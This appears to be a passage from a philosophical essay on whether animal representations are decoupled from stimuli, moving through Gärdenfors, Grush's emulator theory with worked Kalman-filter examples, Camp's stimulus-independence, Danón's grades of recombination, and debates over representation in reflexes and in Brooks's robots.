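Gärdenfors takes the term "inner environment" from Dennett and connects it with Craik's small-scale model, but defines it more narrowly than Dennett does. He defines an animal's inner environment as the system of all its detached representations and the relations between them. This excludes the nausea of Dennett's rat, because the smell of the food cues it.

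The system has to represent how things behave, as well as what and where they are, so that the animal can infer the consequences of its actions. It also has to be reasonably accurate because, as Gärdenfors points out, a monkey that imagines a branch where there is none will soon die.

He proposes testing for the spatial part of an inner environment by seeing whether an animal takes a shortcut once an obstacle has gone. Steering by landmarks alone isn't enough. He also makes what he calls a wild guess that inner environments appeared at about the same time as mammals, because mammals play and seem to dream, while reptiles do neither. Birds may also have something like an inner environment.

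The main use of an inner environment is planning. Gärdenfors adopts a definition from his colleague Agneta Gulz, according to which an animal plans if it represents a goal and a starting situation, and can generate a representation of a partially ordered set of its own actions that leads from the situation to the goal. "Partially ordered" means that some actions must come before others, while the order of the rest doesn't matter. For example, the chimpanzee must break off a twig before stripping it. Gärdenfors adds that the representations of the goal and the actions must be detached, because otherwise the animal has no choice about what to do.

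Gärdenfors denies that the squirrel plans when it stores food for the winter, although it seems to plan further ahead than the chimpanzee. If someone fills its stores, it goes on gathering until the urge has passed. This is good evidence that the squirrel isn't driven by its own representation of a future shortage, much as the wasp's forty trips into her burrow showed that she wasn't really checking it.

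In Gärdenfors's view, the chimpanzee plans, but only for a need it has now. Planning for a future need would also require a detached representation of that need, and in 1995 he saw no evidence of this in any species but our own. Later work has made that claim harder to maintain. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans would take away a suitable tool and bring it back hours later to get food with it.

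### When does one thing stand in for another?

A scar outlasts an injury but doesn't represent it, since the body doesn't use the scar to deal with the injury. So a state can persist in the absence of its cause without being a representation of anything. The American philosopher John Haugeland, in *Representational Genera* (1991), set out three conditions that a representing system meets:

1. It has to coordinate its behaviour with features of the environment that are not always reliably present to it.
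2. It copes with this by having something else stand in for those features and guide its behaviour in their place.
3. The stand-in belongs to a general scheme, which allows a variety of related states to stand in for other things in a systematic way.

A plant that turns its leaves to follow the sun fails the first condition, because the sun can guide the leaves. The third condition excludes one-off arrangements. A knot in a handkerchief can remind someone of an errand, but the knot doesn't determine what a different knot would mean. A map meets this condition, because moving the mark for a village represents the village as being somewhere else.

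The philosopher Andy Clark makes a related distinction between weak and strong stand-ins in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind* (1998). A weak stand-in is an inner state that carries information about something and helps to control behaviour, as certain neurons in a rat's brain do for the direction its head is pointing. A strong stand-in can also control appropriate behaviour when the thing it stands for is absent or doesn't exist. Clark regards strong stand-ins as the clearest cases of internal representation.

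A stand-in for something absent can be outside the head. In *Beyond the Flesh*, Clark (2005) describes someone sketching a barn door they have yet to build, who draws a dotted line to show where a strut will go. The door doesn't exist, but the person's eyes and hands respond to marks on paper throughout. Clark uses such cases to separate two properties that he thinks he had earlier conflated: thinking about something absent and thinking without close interaction with one's surroundings. A stimulus-decoupled representation must work without its own object present, but it may still need other stimuli to sustain it.

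### Why reaching seems to require a model

In *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999), Clark and the American philosopher Rick Grush applied the idea of a stand-in to fast, skilled reaching. Some philosophers and roboticists had argued that intelligent behaviour comes from continuous interaction between body and world, and that talk of inner representations adds nothing. Clark and Josefa Toribio had responded by pointing to "representation-hungry" problems such as planning next year's holiday, but a sceptic could dismiss those as a small part of what minds do. Clark and Grush therefore looked for representations in the kind of behaviour the sceptics thought they could explain best.

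People make important corrections to a reach within its first 70 milliseconds. That is too early for the corrections to depend on signals from the muscles about where the arm is, even though those signals seem to govern them. According to Clark, the signals take at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to have an effect. Experimenters measured this delay by strapping vibrators to people's tendons, which disrupts the signals, and timing how long the movement took to change.

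Engineers face the same problem in chemical plants, where it may be too late to act by the time a gauge shows that a reaction is going wrong. One solution is an emulator, also called a forward model, which is a circuit that receives the system's previous state and a copy of the latest command. It predicts the feedback that will arrive later, so the controller can act without waiting. Clark and Grush argue that the brain does the same, probably with help from the cerebellum.

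The argument from these times is a reason to look for an emulator, but it doesn't prove that there is one. Bhushan and Shadmehr (1999) say only that feedback delays may exceed 100 milliseconds, which is much less than Clark's figure, though still too long for a correction at 70 milliseconds. And spinal reflexes can alter a movement within about 50 milliseconds without any prediction.

Clark and Grush call their position minimal robust representationalism. It is minimal because it doesn't require anything like sentences in the head, and robust because it requires identifiable inner states whose role is to stand in for particular things outside the nervous system. *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on their paper, considers the objection that an emulator is just another physical process, which equations could describe without mentioning representation. It answers that describing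 the process in terms of representation explains why it is organised as it is. For example, if one unit in a model network represents changes in the angle of the elbow, that explains why the unit connects to its neighbours as it does.

An emulator, which is a small world model of the animal's own body, also differs from the kind of causal knowledge that Papineau thinks most animals have. That knowledge consists of habits, which link a situation, and perhaps a want, to an action. Because an emulator links a state and an action to a result, it could in principle predict the likely result of an action that the animal has never performed.

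### Grush's emulator step by step

Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, gives the idea a mathematical form using the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for estimating the state of a system from unreliable measurements. His example is a ship's navigation team, which predicts the ship's current position from its last estimated position, speed and rudder angle. The team then takes bearings on landmarks and moves its estimate part of the way towards the position they indicate. It should trust the bearings more when winds and currents are unpredictable, and its own prediction more when the bearings are poor.

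For an arm, let *r*(*t*) be its actual state at time *t*, and *S*(*t*) the signal from the senses:

*r*(*t*) = *Vr*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*) + *n*(*t*)

*S*(*t*) = *Or*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)

Here *V* describes how the arm's state would change by itself, *e* is the effect of the motor command, and *n* is any unpredictable disturbance. *O* describes how the senses measure the arm, and *m* is the error in that measurement. The emulator has no direct access to *r*. It first makes a prediction from its previous estimate and a copy of the command, and then corrects the prediction using the signal:

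prediction(*t*) = *V* × estimate(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*)

estimate(*t*) = prediction(*t*) + *K* × [*S*(*t*) − *O* × prediction(*t*)]

The term in square brackets is the difference between the signal that arrived and the signal the emulator predicted. The Kalman gain, *K*, determines how much of that difference is used in the correction. In this simplified notation, it also converts the difference from sensory terms back into a state of the arm.

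Suppose a hand moves along a line and only its position matters. It stays put unless commanded to move, and the sensory signal gives its position directly, so *V* and *O* are both 1. Let the gain be 0.5. The hand starts at 0, and the brain commands a move of 10 centimetres. A sleeve catches on the table, and the hand reaches only 8. The sensory signal is slightly off and gives 7. The emulator predicted 10, so the difference is −3, and adding half of that to the prediction gives an estimate of 8.5. This is closer to the hand's true position than either the prediction or the signal.

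The brain then commands another 10 centimetres, and this time nothing blocks the movement. The table shows both steps, followed by a run with the body disconnected.

| Run | Step | Command | Actual position | Prediction | Sensed position | Gain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the body | 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| With the body | 2 | 10 | 18 | 18.5 | 19 | 0.5 | 18.75 |
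| Body disconnected | 1 | 10, blocked | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Body disconnected | 2 | 10, blocked | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On the second step with the body, the correction makes the estimate slightly worse, because the signal happened to be further from the truth than the prediction was. A well-chosen gain reduces the average error over many steps but can't guarantee an improvement on each one. A gain of 1 would make the estimate a copy of the sensory signal, while a gain of 0 would leave it 2 centimetres too high, because nothing would correct for the sleeve.

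Grush's main evidence that the brain works in roughly this way comes from an experiment by Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan (1995). People moved a hand without seeing it and then judged where it was. They tended to overestimate how far it had moved. This error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to about a second, and shrank for longer movements. An emulator with a gain between 0 and 1 would behave like this if its predictions ran slightly ahead of the arm. The error would build up early in a movement, when there is no feedback to correct the predictions, and decline once feedback arrived. Wolpert and colleagues argued that neither prediction alone nor feedback alone could explain the pattern. This is stronger evidence than the reaction times because it shows something about how people combine prediction and feedback.

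### How to imagine a movement

Grush argues that the same circuit can produce imagery if the brain sets the gain to zero, so that the senses no longer affect the estimate, and blocks the motor command before it reaches the muscles. In the last two rows of the table, the hand stays at 0 while the emulator simulates a movement to 10 and then to 20.

If the brain blocked the command but left the gain at 0.5, feedback from the resting hand would interfere with the imagined movement. The first prediction would be 10 centimetres, the sensed position would be 0, and the estimate would be 5. The next estimate would be 7.5. However many 10-centimetre moves the brain commanded, the imagined hand would never get past 10, because the correction would pull it back further each time.

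There is plenty of evidence that imagining a movement is similar to making it. People take about as long to imagine an action as to perform it, and many of the brain's motor areas, including the cerebellum, are active in both cases. Mental rehearsal can also improve performance in sport. Grush concedes that none of this shows that an emulator is involved. Some researchers hold that imagery is only activity in the motor areas with the body disengaged. He replies that a motor plan specifies muscle tensions or joint angles, whereas an imagined movement is something like the feeling of moving, so some mechanism has to convert the plan into the feeling. Similarly, a pilot who moves their hands and feet in an empty room needs a flight simulator to get instrument readings.

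Grush finds some support in people who have lost a limb and still seem to feel it. When they can't move the phantom limb, the real one had often been paralysed for a time before the amputation. Grush suggests that the emulator learned during the paralysis that commands had no effect, and kept predicting this after the limb was gone. This evidence is suggestive at best, since his source for the pattern is a personal communication from the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran, and he notes that there are exceptions.

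An emulator of the arm represents only the body. The psychology blog post *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), about a book by the philosopher Anthony Chemero, mentions this as a weakness because it leaves unclear how a representation could come to be about the environment. A program that Bartlett Mel described in 1986 gives part of an answer. A robot in a simulated world of wire-frame shapes learned to predict its next view from its current view and its movement. It could then shut off its visual input and its wheels or legs, issue motor commands anyway, and produce a series of views as if it were walking around an object.

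Blocking a command does not make a representation response-decoupled, just as a rat pup's perception of a nipple is still tied to feeding when the pup is sated. A state that represents the elbow may have no use except in reaching, real or imagined. Clark accepts that the contents of emulators remain closely tied to the body and its actions. Pezzulo (2011), in *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation*, is more optimistic. He argues that by imagining lifting a cup, a person can turn the skill of lifting it into knowledge of how heavy it is. That knowledge could help with other decisions, such as whether to buy more wine or use the cup as a paperweight. This seems right about people, but it relies on a further ability to use the result of an imagined action for another purpose, which the emulator doesn't provide by itself.

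### An emulator that never runs alone

Suppose an animal has an emulator for its limbs but cannot set the gain to zero or block a command. The emulator runs when and only when the animal moves. Philosophers disagree about whether to call it decoupled.

Chemero's definitions suggest that an emulator is a decouplable representation, meaning one that can at least sometimes do its job when its target isn't currently causing it. Early in a reach, the emulator starts working before any feedback about the movement arrives. It may also keep working through short interruptions in feedback. Grush cites a study by Biren Mehta and Stefan Schaal in which people balanced a pole while the experimenters briefly blocked their view of it. The results suggested a mechanism like a Kalman filter.

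This standard is easy to meet, and many fast-moving animals probably meet it. If it is the right standard, decoupling can't distinguish thinking from reacting, and Christensen's complaint that Sterelny's definition includes nearly every animal would apply here too. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith sets a much stricter standard: a frog represents a fly, rather than merely tracking it, only if its grasp of where the fly is can survive the loss of contact. But even surviving a short gap may not show much, since a weight on a spring also keeps moving for a while after the push that started it.

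In *The Architecture of Representation* (1997), Grush himself reserved the word "representation" for a model that an agent uses offline, to try out actions without suffering the consequences. He called states that merely keep up with the world "presentations". He compared them to two chessboards, one for following a game in progress and another for trying out moves. On this view, an emulator that never runs offline yields only presentations.

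That seems too restrictive, since the emulator in the example could be wrong about the hand, and the brain used its mistaken output. Pezzulo counts forward models as representing even when they run only during action. Gładziejewski's (2015) account in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* is also compatible with this view. He lists four marks of a representational mechanism: it resembles its object in structure, guides action, can be decoupled and can detect its own errors. A mechanism with all four certainly represents, but he doesn't claim that each one is necessary.

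How the emulator works may matter more than when it runs. It might have separate parts for the elbow's angle, the arm's momentum and so on, which affect one another as the real quantities do. Or it might look up the closest match in a large table of past commands and their results. Grush assumes the first but says either will do for basic control. Calvo Garzón (2004) objects that the choice is crucial to whether the theory is about representation at all. Haugeland's third condition partly supports this objection, because it is hard to find anything in such a table that stands for the elbow.

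Offline use still has a strong claim as a test of thought, though. An emulator that never runs alone gets its copy of a command when the command is already on its way to the muscles. It can help correct a reach, but it can't show beforehand that the reach is a bad idea. In the example, the emulator predicts 10 only because the brain has already sent the hand a command to move. *Computational Thinkers* accepts that an emulator of this kind may be possible and may even represent, but places the interesting divide where a creature can run the model offline for imagery and planning.

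An emulator "could run offline" if the creature has some means of shutting out the senses and holding back the movement. It would be odd to require that the creature has actually run it offline, since someone who has never imagined throwing a javelin can still imagine it if asked. But if the phrase meant only that a surgeon or an engineer could rewire the circuit to run offline, every emulator would qualify. Two animals might therefore have identical emulators, but only one might be able to disconnect its emulator and try out an action internally. An observer could not tell which one by watching them reach for things.

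An emulator that ran only offline could not keep up with changes in the body it models. Limbs grow and muscles weaken, and an emulator can adjust to these changes only by comparing its predictions with real feedback. Offline, the gain is zero, so feedback does not correct the emulator. If a person's arm has weakened since they last used it, they may imagine lifting something successfully, with no way to tell from the imagining that the real lift would fail.

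## Whether the stimulus decides what is thought: Camp's criterion

Even when an animal represents something absent, a present stimulus may have determined what it represents. This point is central to the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's account of thought in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009).

A honeybee that watches a dance in the hive represents distant nectar, but the dance determines which location it represents. The dancer runs in a straight line while waggling its body. The duration of the run corresponds to the food's distance, and the angle of the run corresponds to the food's direction. A different dance would have sent the watching bee somewhere else, and without a dance it would probably not have thought of either place.

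A rat in a water maze is in a similar position. In this test, which the neuroscientist Richard Morris introduced in 1981, a rat swims around a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. With practice, it swims almost straight to the platform from any side of the pool, guided by what it can see around the room. The rat can't see the platform, but the water, the view of the room and its wish to get out are together enough to determine that it thinks of the platform and where it thinks the platform is.

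Gärdenfors mainly asked whether the thing an animal represents is absent, while Camp asks what causes the representation. On her account, a creature has conceptual thought if it can form many of the thoughts its abilities allow without a present stimulus to trigger them. She calls this ability stimulus-independence. It is more demanding than stimulus-decoupling, because a representation can be active when its object is absent and still depend on some other stimulus to trigger it.

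### The same thoughts, reached in different ways

Camp relies on systematic recombination, the ability to use the parts of one thought in others, to say which thoughts a creature's abilities allow. Someone who can think that the lower road is flooded and that the upper road is icy can also think that the lower road is icy and that the upper road is flooded. Each thought combines a concept of a particular thing with a concept of a property, and the thinker can reuse either concept.

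The British philosopher Gareth Evans turned this into a requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his Generality Constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they have a conception of. They must also be able to think that *b* is *F*, for every particular *b* they can think about. Someone with concepts of ten things and ten properties therefore has a hundred simple thoughts available. Evans made an exception, which Camp rejects, for combinations that put the wrong kinds of thing together, such as the thought that Julius Caesar is a prime number.

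People come close to meeting the constraint. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, gives the example of a violent, introverted pianist who is five feet tall. Readers can immediately think about such a person, though few will have met one. Shea contrasts this with the brain's map of space, which can represent how far apart two places are but not which has the higher rent per square foot.

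If having concepts requires meeting the strict constraint, nonhuman animals probably have none. Camp and the philosopher Peter Carruthers are more lenient, and Carruthers argues that even bees recombine a few concepts. He thinks a bee can represent nectar as 200 metres north of the hive or 400 metres south of it, and can also represent the hive as 200 metres north of the nectar.

Camp mainly distinguishes two ways such combinations come about. In causal-counterfactual recombination, a creature would form each combination if the right stimulus affected it, but not otherwise. In full-blown recombination, the creature can generate the combinations itself. A bee and a person might be capable of the same hundred thoughts, but the bee would have each one only when a dance prompted it. Camp describes creatures limited in this way as "passive reactors, at the mercy of their environments". She includes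 internal stimuli too, so an animal that thinks of food only when hungry is still reacting.

### Means, ends and language

Camp places some animals between the two kinds, namely those capable of instrumental reasoning, which means working out how to get what one wants. In a later paper, she and Eli Shupe say that such a reasoner identifies a state of affairs that is neither actual nor desirable in itself, and tries to bring it about because it will contribute to a goal.

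Gärdenfors's chimpanzee would qualify if it does represent the twig it sets out to make. It doesn't want a stripped twig for its own sake, so its hunger can lead it to think of one only by way of what the twig would do. It must also keep the imagined twig separate from its representation of how things are, or it would try to fish with a twig it hadn't made. Its freedom is still limited, since it thinks of the twig because it wants termites now, and nothing in this behaviour suggests that it could think about twigs for any other purpose.

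Camp uses this middle case against philosophers who hold that thought requires language. Donald Davidson argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be mistaken, which it can learn only by interpreting what others say. John McDowell held that concepts belong to a capacity he called spontaneity, which lets a thinker step back from how things seem and ask whether there is good reason to believe they are that way. In his view, people acquire this capacity by learning a language, while other animals respond to immediate biological needs.

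Camp agrees that thinking is active but denies that this activity requires language. Language helps a great deal, since a speaker can combine almost any noun with almost any verb at any time. But an animal that works out which tool it needs is already doing more than reacting, even without words. Davidson could reply that the animal has no notion of being mistaken. Perhaps it can't think about its own thoughts, but it can still be wrong about which stick will work, find this out and fetch another. Camp's answer seems sufficient unless one has already decided that only reflection on one's own beliefs counts as thought.

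### Danón's four grades

Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, divides each of Camp's two kinds of recombination into two grades. The grades differ in what must be true for an animal to be able to think that *a* is *F*.

| Grade | When the animal can think that *a* is *F* | Danón's example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow causal-counterfactual | Only when a stimulus indicates that *a* is *F* here and now | Shorebirds defending their nests |
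| Broad causal-counterfactual | Also when a stimulus indicates that *a* was *F*, will be *F* or is *F* somewhere else | Honeybees following a dance |
| Lean spontaneous | Whatever the present stimuli, provided that experience or an innate representation has supplied the thought | Chimpanzees bringing tools to a termite nest |
| Robust spontaneous | Whatever the present stimuli, even if the thought is entirely new | A crow bending a wire into a hook |

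The shorebirds are American avocets and black-necked stilts, which Tex Sordahl studied in the field. He found that birds with eggs reacted more aggressively than birds with chicks to gulls, which eat eggs, and less aggressively to herons, which eat chicks. Birds that had lost their broods didn't react to predators at all. Danón suggests that the birds combine representations of predators with representations of the danger each one poses, but only when a predator is in view. This is the weakest of the four examples, because a separate link from each predator to a response at each stage of nesting would produce the same behaviour without any reusable concepts. Danón assumes from the start that some animals have concepts, so she doesn't try to rule out this explanation.

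The chimpanzees live in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo. They arrive at termite nests already carrying a stick to puncture the ground above an underground nest, or a stick to fish termites out through the hole. They are a better example than Gärdenfors's chimpanzee, which had just been at the mound when it went to make its stick. Chimpanzees often fish for termites, so Danón credits them with an old thought that they can have unprompted. Picking up a stick could still be the first step in a habitual trip.

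Danón's other evidence for this grade comes from an experiment by Gema Martin-Ordas and colleagues (2010). Great apes watched someone hide a grape and some frozen juice, which they preferred. They could choose one of the two after five minutes or after an hour, by which time the juice would have melted. They chose the juice after five minutes and the grape after an hour. Nothing they could see indicated whether the juice had melted. But they were choosing among the hiding places, which may well have reminded them of the food.

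The crow was Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow that Alex Weir and colleagues studied in 2002. Betty and a male were choosing between a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of an upright tube. On the fifth trial the male took the hooked wire away. Betty tried the straight one several times without success, then bent it into a hook and pulled up the bucket. When the researchers later gave her only straight wire, she made a hook on most trials. Danón argues that Betty, who had no known experience of bending wire, represented the wire as having a property she had never known it to have.

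This case became weaker in 2016, when Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught New Caledonian crows bend the plant stems they use as tools. Betty may have been applying a habit of her species to a new material. The rooks that Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery tested in 2009 are a better example, because rooks don't use tools in the wild. All four rooks bent wire into hooks and got the food.

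Danón sets internal stimuli aside to keep the scheme simple, which makes her two spontaneous grades easier to reach than Camp's full-blown recombination. The chimpanzees, the crow and the rooks were all trying to get food. Hunger may restrict an animal to thinking about ways to eat, even though it doesn't indicate a hook. Danón conjectures that animals recombine concepts freely only in a few areas that matter for survival.

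### Thinking that starts with a thought

Psychologists who study concepts usually show people something and record how they classify it. Shea is more interested in thinking that begins with a thought rather than a current stimulus. He describes planning a dinner while at a farmers' market, where a special offer on sea bass gives him some ideas. While standing by the fish, he imagines it with squash and dislikes the combination, then imagines it with fennel, wonders whether to roast the fennel, and remembers that another stall has chick peas.

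His model of how a brain can do this draws on research on place cells, neurons that each become active when an animal is at a particular spot. As the animal explores, cells for neighbouring spots become linked, so that activity in one tends to set off activity in the next. The links come to mirror the layout of the place. To plan a route, the brain temporarily disconnects the cells from the senses and from movement, just as Grush's emulator is disconnected when the gain is zero and the command is blocked. It then runs through possible routes, selects the shortest and reconnects the cells to guide the animal along it.

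The rat's swim in the pool gives no sign of stimulus-independence, but its map of space may be able to run without matching sensory input. If so, the rat has some of the freedom Camp describes, though only in thinking about places.

Shea argues that concepts let people do the same with nearly everything they know. A concept can combine with other concepts in a thought, and it is connected to stored information about how things look, feel, move and taste. A new combination of concepts can therefore start a simulation of something the thinker has never encountered. The simulation may use knowledge that the thinker can't state. In one series of experiments, people had to predict when water would spill from a tilted glass. They usually got it wrong by reasoning, but could get it right by imagining tipping the glass.

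In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) treats independence from the stimulus as a matter of degree. Deliberate thinking depends on working memory, which keeps a small amount of information active, and attention affects what working memory contains. A sudden change in the surroundings tends to capture attention, while the thinker's goals can direct it elsewhere. The better a creature can control its attention, the less its choices depend on what is in front of it. People differ in this ability, and researchers can measure part of it by testing whether someone can resist glancing at a flickering light.

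### Having a concept and being able to use it

Camp presents stimulus-independence as a condition for having concepts. Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, rejects this condition. He follows the philosopher Jerry Fodor in treating concepts as symbols in the mind. On this view, a creature's cognitive abilities result from processes that operate on those symbols. If symbols explain abilities, abilities can't also be what makes something a symbol, because the explanation would be circular.

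He supports this view with a thought experiment in which a creature uses a concept to recognise things it perceives, but has too little working memory to keep the concept active once they are gone. Surgeons then implant a chip that only adds memory, and the creature can now use the concept at any time and combine it freely with others. The chip didn't supply the concept, so the creature must have had it all along. Camp already accepts that a psychological trauma or a strange chemical reaction could stop people from combining concepts they have. Quilty-Dunn sees no reason why a limitation that evolved as a normal part of an animal's brain should be any different.

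Quilty-Dunn also argues that perception itself uses concepts. In an experiment he cites, people kept track of objects on a screen while some changed colour. The change disrupted tracking when the object was a banana but not when it was a bucket. Bananas are typically yellow and buckets have no typical colour, so the visual system seems to have used the category *banana* to determine whether colour mattered. He thinks infants and many other animals track objects with representations of the same general kind, whether or not they can reason with them.

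A defender of Camp could say that a concept is a state that a creature could use without prompting if the rest of its mind were suitable. Quilty-Dunn thinks even a follower of Fodor could accept this, but points out that it gives up much of the appeal of Camp's account, which was supposed to tie concepts to things a creature can observably do. The creature without a chip can't do them. Danón treats having concepts as a matter of degree, so that an animal whose representations depend strictly on present stimuli can still have concepts in a weak sense.

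It is simpler to concede the point about concepts and use Camp's criterion to identify thinking. Before the operation, the surgeons' patient could recognise a predator. The chip also let it consider where predators might be when none was around. Even if Quilty-Dunn is right that the patient didn't gain a concept, this new ability is the kind that separates thinking from reacting.

In *An adverbialist approach to the perception-cognition distinction*, O'Callaghan proposes to distinguish perception from cognition by how a creature exercises its capacities, and the same capacity can belong to both. Beck and O'Callaghan give the approximate sense of number as an example. A person can use it to judge roughly how many birds are on a wire or, with closed eyes, to compare two imagined flocks. On this approach, stimulus-independence is a way of using a concept, and Quilty-Dunn's creature has the concept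 but can't use it that way.

### Is any thought unprompted?

Most human thoughts, perhaps all, have some outside cause. Rain on the window starts someone thinking about the lower road, and a special offer starts Shea planning a meal. Quilty-Dunn remarks that much mental activity might happen to begin and end with some pattern of stimulation, and that a definition broad enough to include all of it might not pick out anything unified. If Camp's criterion required thoughts with no outside cause, probably nobody would meet it, and a language model, which produces nothing until it receives a prompt, would fail no matter what it did after that.

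On the other hand, requiring only that a thought can outlast its stimulus would be too weak. The bee keeps heading for the nectar after the dance ends, but the dance determined where it would go.

A stimulus can start a train of thought without determining where it leads. The special offer doesn't specify fennel, and another shopper at the same stall, with a broken oven or a guest who hates fennel, would have thought of a different meal. The dance, by contrast, specifies a place, and the bee has evolved to represent that place in response.

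However, when a stimulus doesn't determine what a creature represents next, what comes next might be random. A rat's place cells can replay routes while it sleeps. This replay probably helps to fix memories, but it doesn't show that the rat is considering where to go. The thinking is the creature's own only if what comes next depends on what the creature is trying to do or find out.

We can therefore restate Camp's criterion without requiring unprompted thoughts. A creature thinks independently of the stimulus to the extent that its present stimuli and needs don't determine which of many thoughts it forms, and its aims, knowledge and earlier thoughts do. A bee that ignores a dance pointing to a lake meets this standard to a very small degree, because its memory affects whether it accepts the location. But the dance still determines which location it considers.

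An experimenter could test for this kind of independence by giving an animal a different task in the same surroundings. If its thinking depends on its aims, it should consider different things and change its behaviour accordingly. If the experimenter then keeps the task the same and changes something irrelevant in the surroundings, the animal should behave as before. The tasks would have to be new to the animal, because training can link each familiar task to its own response, as it might in the rat that presses a lever when hungry and pulls a chain when thirsty.

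## The case against decoupling as the dividing line

Sterelny, Gärdenfors and Camp disagree about what a state must be free from, but all treat some kind of freedom as the mark of an important change. Some of their critics find representation well before any decoupling, in simple reflexes. Others think a creature can deal even with absent things without representing anything.

### Information in a reflex

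Some molluscs shut their shells when a shadow falls on them, because light-sensitive cells respond to the sudden darkness and trigger the closing. The philosopher William Ramsey compares such cells to the firing pin of a gun. The pin's movement makes it more probable that someone has pulled the trigger, so in one sense it carries information, but that has nothing to do with the pin's job. A popular way to exclude mere links in a causal chain from counting as representations is to require that a representation be decoupled from any specific stimulus condition. Ganson argues against this requirement in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*.

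The requirement is weaker than stimulus-decoupling, since a state with several possible triggers could meet it even if the state was never active in the absence of what it stood for. So if a state can represent something without meeting this requirement, stimulus-decoupling can't be necessary for representation either.

The hardest case for Ganson comes from the American philosopher Fred Dretske. Some brightly coloured frogs are so poisonous that a predator can't survive eating one and learn from it, so the habit of avoiding their colours has to evolve by natural selection. Suppose a group of these predators is isolated where the only brightly coloured frogs are harmless mimics. The colours no longer indicate poison, but the predators go on avoiding them. Dretske concluded that the information the colours carried doesn't explain the behaviour, which would be the same without it. By contrast,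 a predator that had learned to avoid wasps would usually change its behaviour once their colours stopped predicting a sting.

Ganson replies that information explains why the behaviour succeeds, even if it doesn't explain why it occurs. The isolated predators still avoid the frogs, but they now miss out on good food. If molluscs move to a habitat without predators, their reflex works as before, but every closure is a false alarm. In both cases the stimulus still triggers the same response, and only what the stimulus indicates has changed. The same was true of the cockroach that wasted more of its escape runs where predators were rare.

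This test alone is too easy to pass. A hare's white coat hides it against snow, and in a normal winter, snow is more likely when the coat is white. If no snow falls, the coat no longer hides the hare, although nothing in the hare has changed. So the coat passes the test, but it doesn't represent snow. It seems to lack a structure that Ganson also describes, in which a sender produces a signal in response to a stimulus and a receiver uses the signal to produce an activity. The mollusc's light-sensitive cells and muscles have this structure, but nothing in the hare uses the colour of its coat as a signal. Ganson even relies on this structure alone in the case of the pupil, which has to adjust to the light itself and not to something the light indicates.

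### The cricket's bat detector

Artiga goes further in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, arguing that many simple detectors represent in the full sense, as beliefs do. Artiga uses "detector" to mean a largely innate mechanism that produces a specific effect when triggered by a specific stimulus.

One example is the system that helps a cricket escape from bats, which hunt by ultrasound. About a quarter of the cricket's 60 to 70 auditory receptors respond mainly to high frequencies, and these excite a neuron called AN2. When AN2 fires, the cricket steers away.

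Artiga argues that AN2's activity does what people expect of a representation. It can be false, since the neuron may fire when there is no bat. Treating it as a signal also led researchers to ask which aspect of the firing mattered, and they found that bursts, not isolated spikes, predict the cricket's turns.

Artiga also thinks that content explains behaviour, especially when behaviour goes wrong. A male clothes moth flies into a pheromone trap because something in the moth represents a female that is ready to mate, although there is no female there to cause the flight. A critic could answer that the pheromone causes the flight, that the moth's response to pheromones evolved because it used to lead to females, and that talk of representation adds nothing. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, replies that this objection treats two descriptions of one fact as rivals. Teleosemantic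 theories explain content by biological function, and they hold that a state is a representation because it has the right function within a system of senders and receivers. The reply works only if some such theory is true. But the objection can't be used to refute these theories, because it works only if they are all false.

A state must be able to occur when what it stands for is absent, or it could never be wrong. Artiga points out that philosophers sometimes confuse this with the ability to use a state offline, for instance in reasoning. AN2 can fire when no bat is present, but the cricket may have no way to activate it to consider what a bat would do.

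In an early paper, Sterelny gave a reason for treating flexibility as necessary for representation. Piping plovers lure predators away from their nests with a distracting display, and they take account of the predator's distance and line of approach. If one cue were missing, another would probably alert them. Argentine ants will remove even live pupae if they smell dead. Sterelny concluded that the plovers represent a danger, whereas the ants only respond to a stimulus.

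Artiga answers that if dead ants had smelled different, the species would probably have evolved to respond to that smell, as other species have. Sterelny could object that this imagines a different evolutionary history. But if such histories don't count, Artiga argues, innate human representations would fail the test too, such as the one that may make five-month-old babies respond to spider-like shapes. Artiga seems right that the plover's advantage lies in how well it tracks a danger, and the ant's state could still be about corpses without that advantage.

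AN2's activity qualifies as a representation because it stands for something and can misrepresent it. By this standard, though, representation is very common. When the blood is too concentrated, the brain releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water. Artiga accepts that vasopressin may be a representation too. If so, representing something isn't enough to show that a creature thinks.

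Decoupling would then separate kinds of representation instead of marking where representation starts. That is a problem for anyone who defines representation in terms of decoupling, but not for Millikan, who already counted the hen's call as a representation, or for Sterelny, whose term "decoupled representation" leaves room for other kinds. It also doesn't matter here whether Christensen is right that nearly every animal has decoupling in Sterelny's sense. Which representations a creature can think with remains an open question, and it becomes more pressing if even hormones represent.

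### Brooks's robots and the problems they avoid

Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed building intelligent machines without the central model of the world that most AI researchers then thought essential. His slogan was "the world is its own best model". *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes how Brooks began with simple circuits that linked sensors to motors, then added layers that could block or replace the signals in the existing ones. In a robot called Allen, one layer avoided obstacles, a second made the robot wander and a third sent it to explore distant places. No part of Allen built a complete model of the room and planned a route through it.

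These robots may have used more representation than the slogan suggests. Brooks himself wrote of an "internal representation" in Allen, in which each sonar echo represented a repulsive force. Another robot, Toto, built a simple map as it wandered and kept track of its place on it. Müller concludes that Brooks gave up central control rather than representation.

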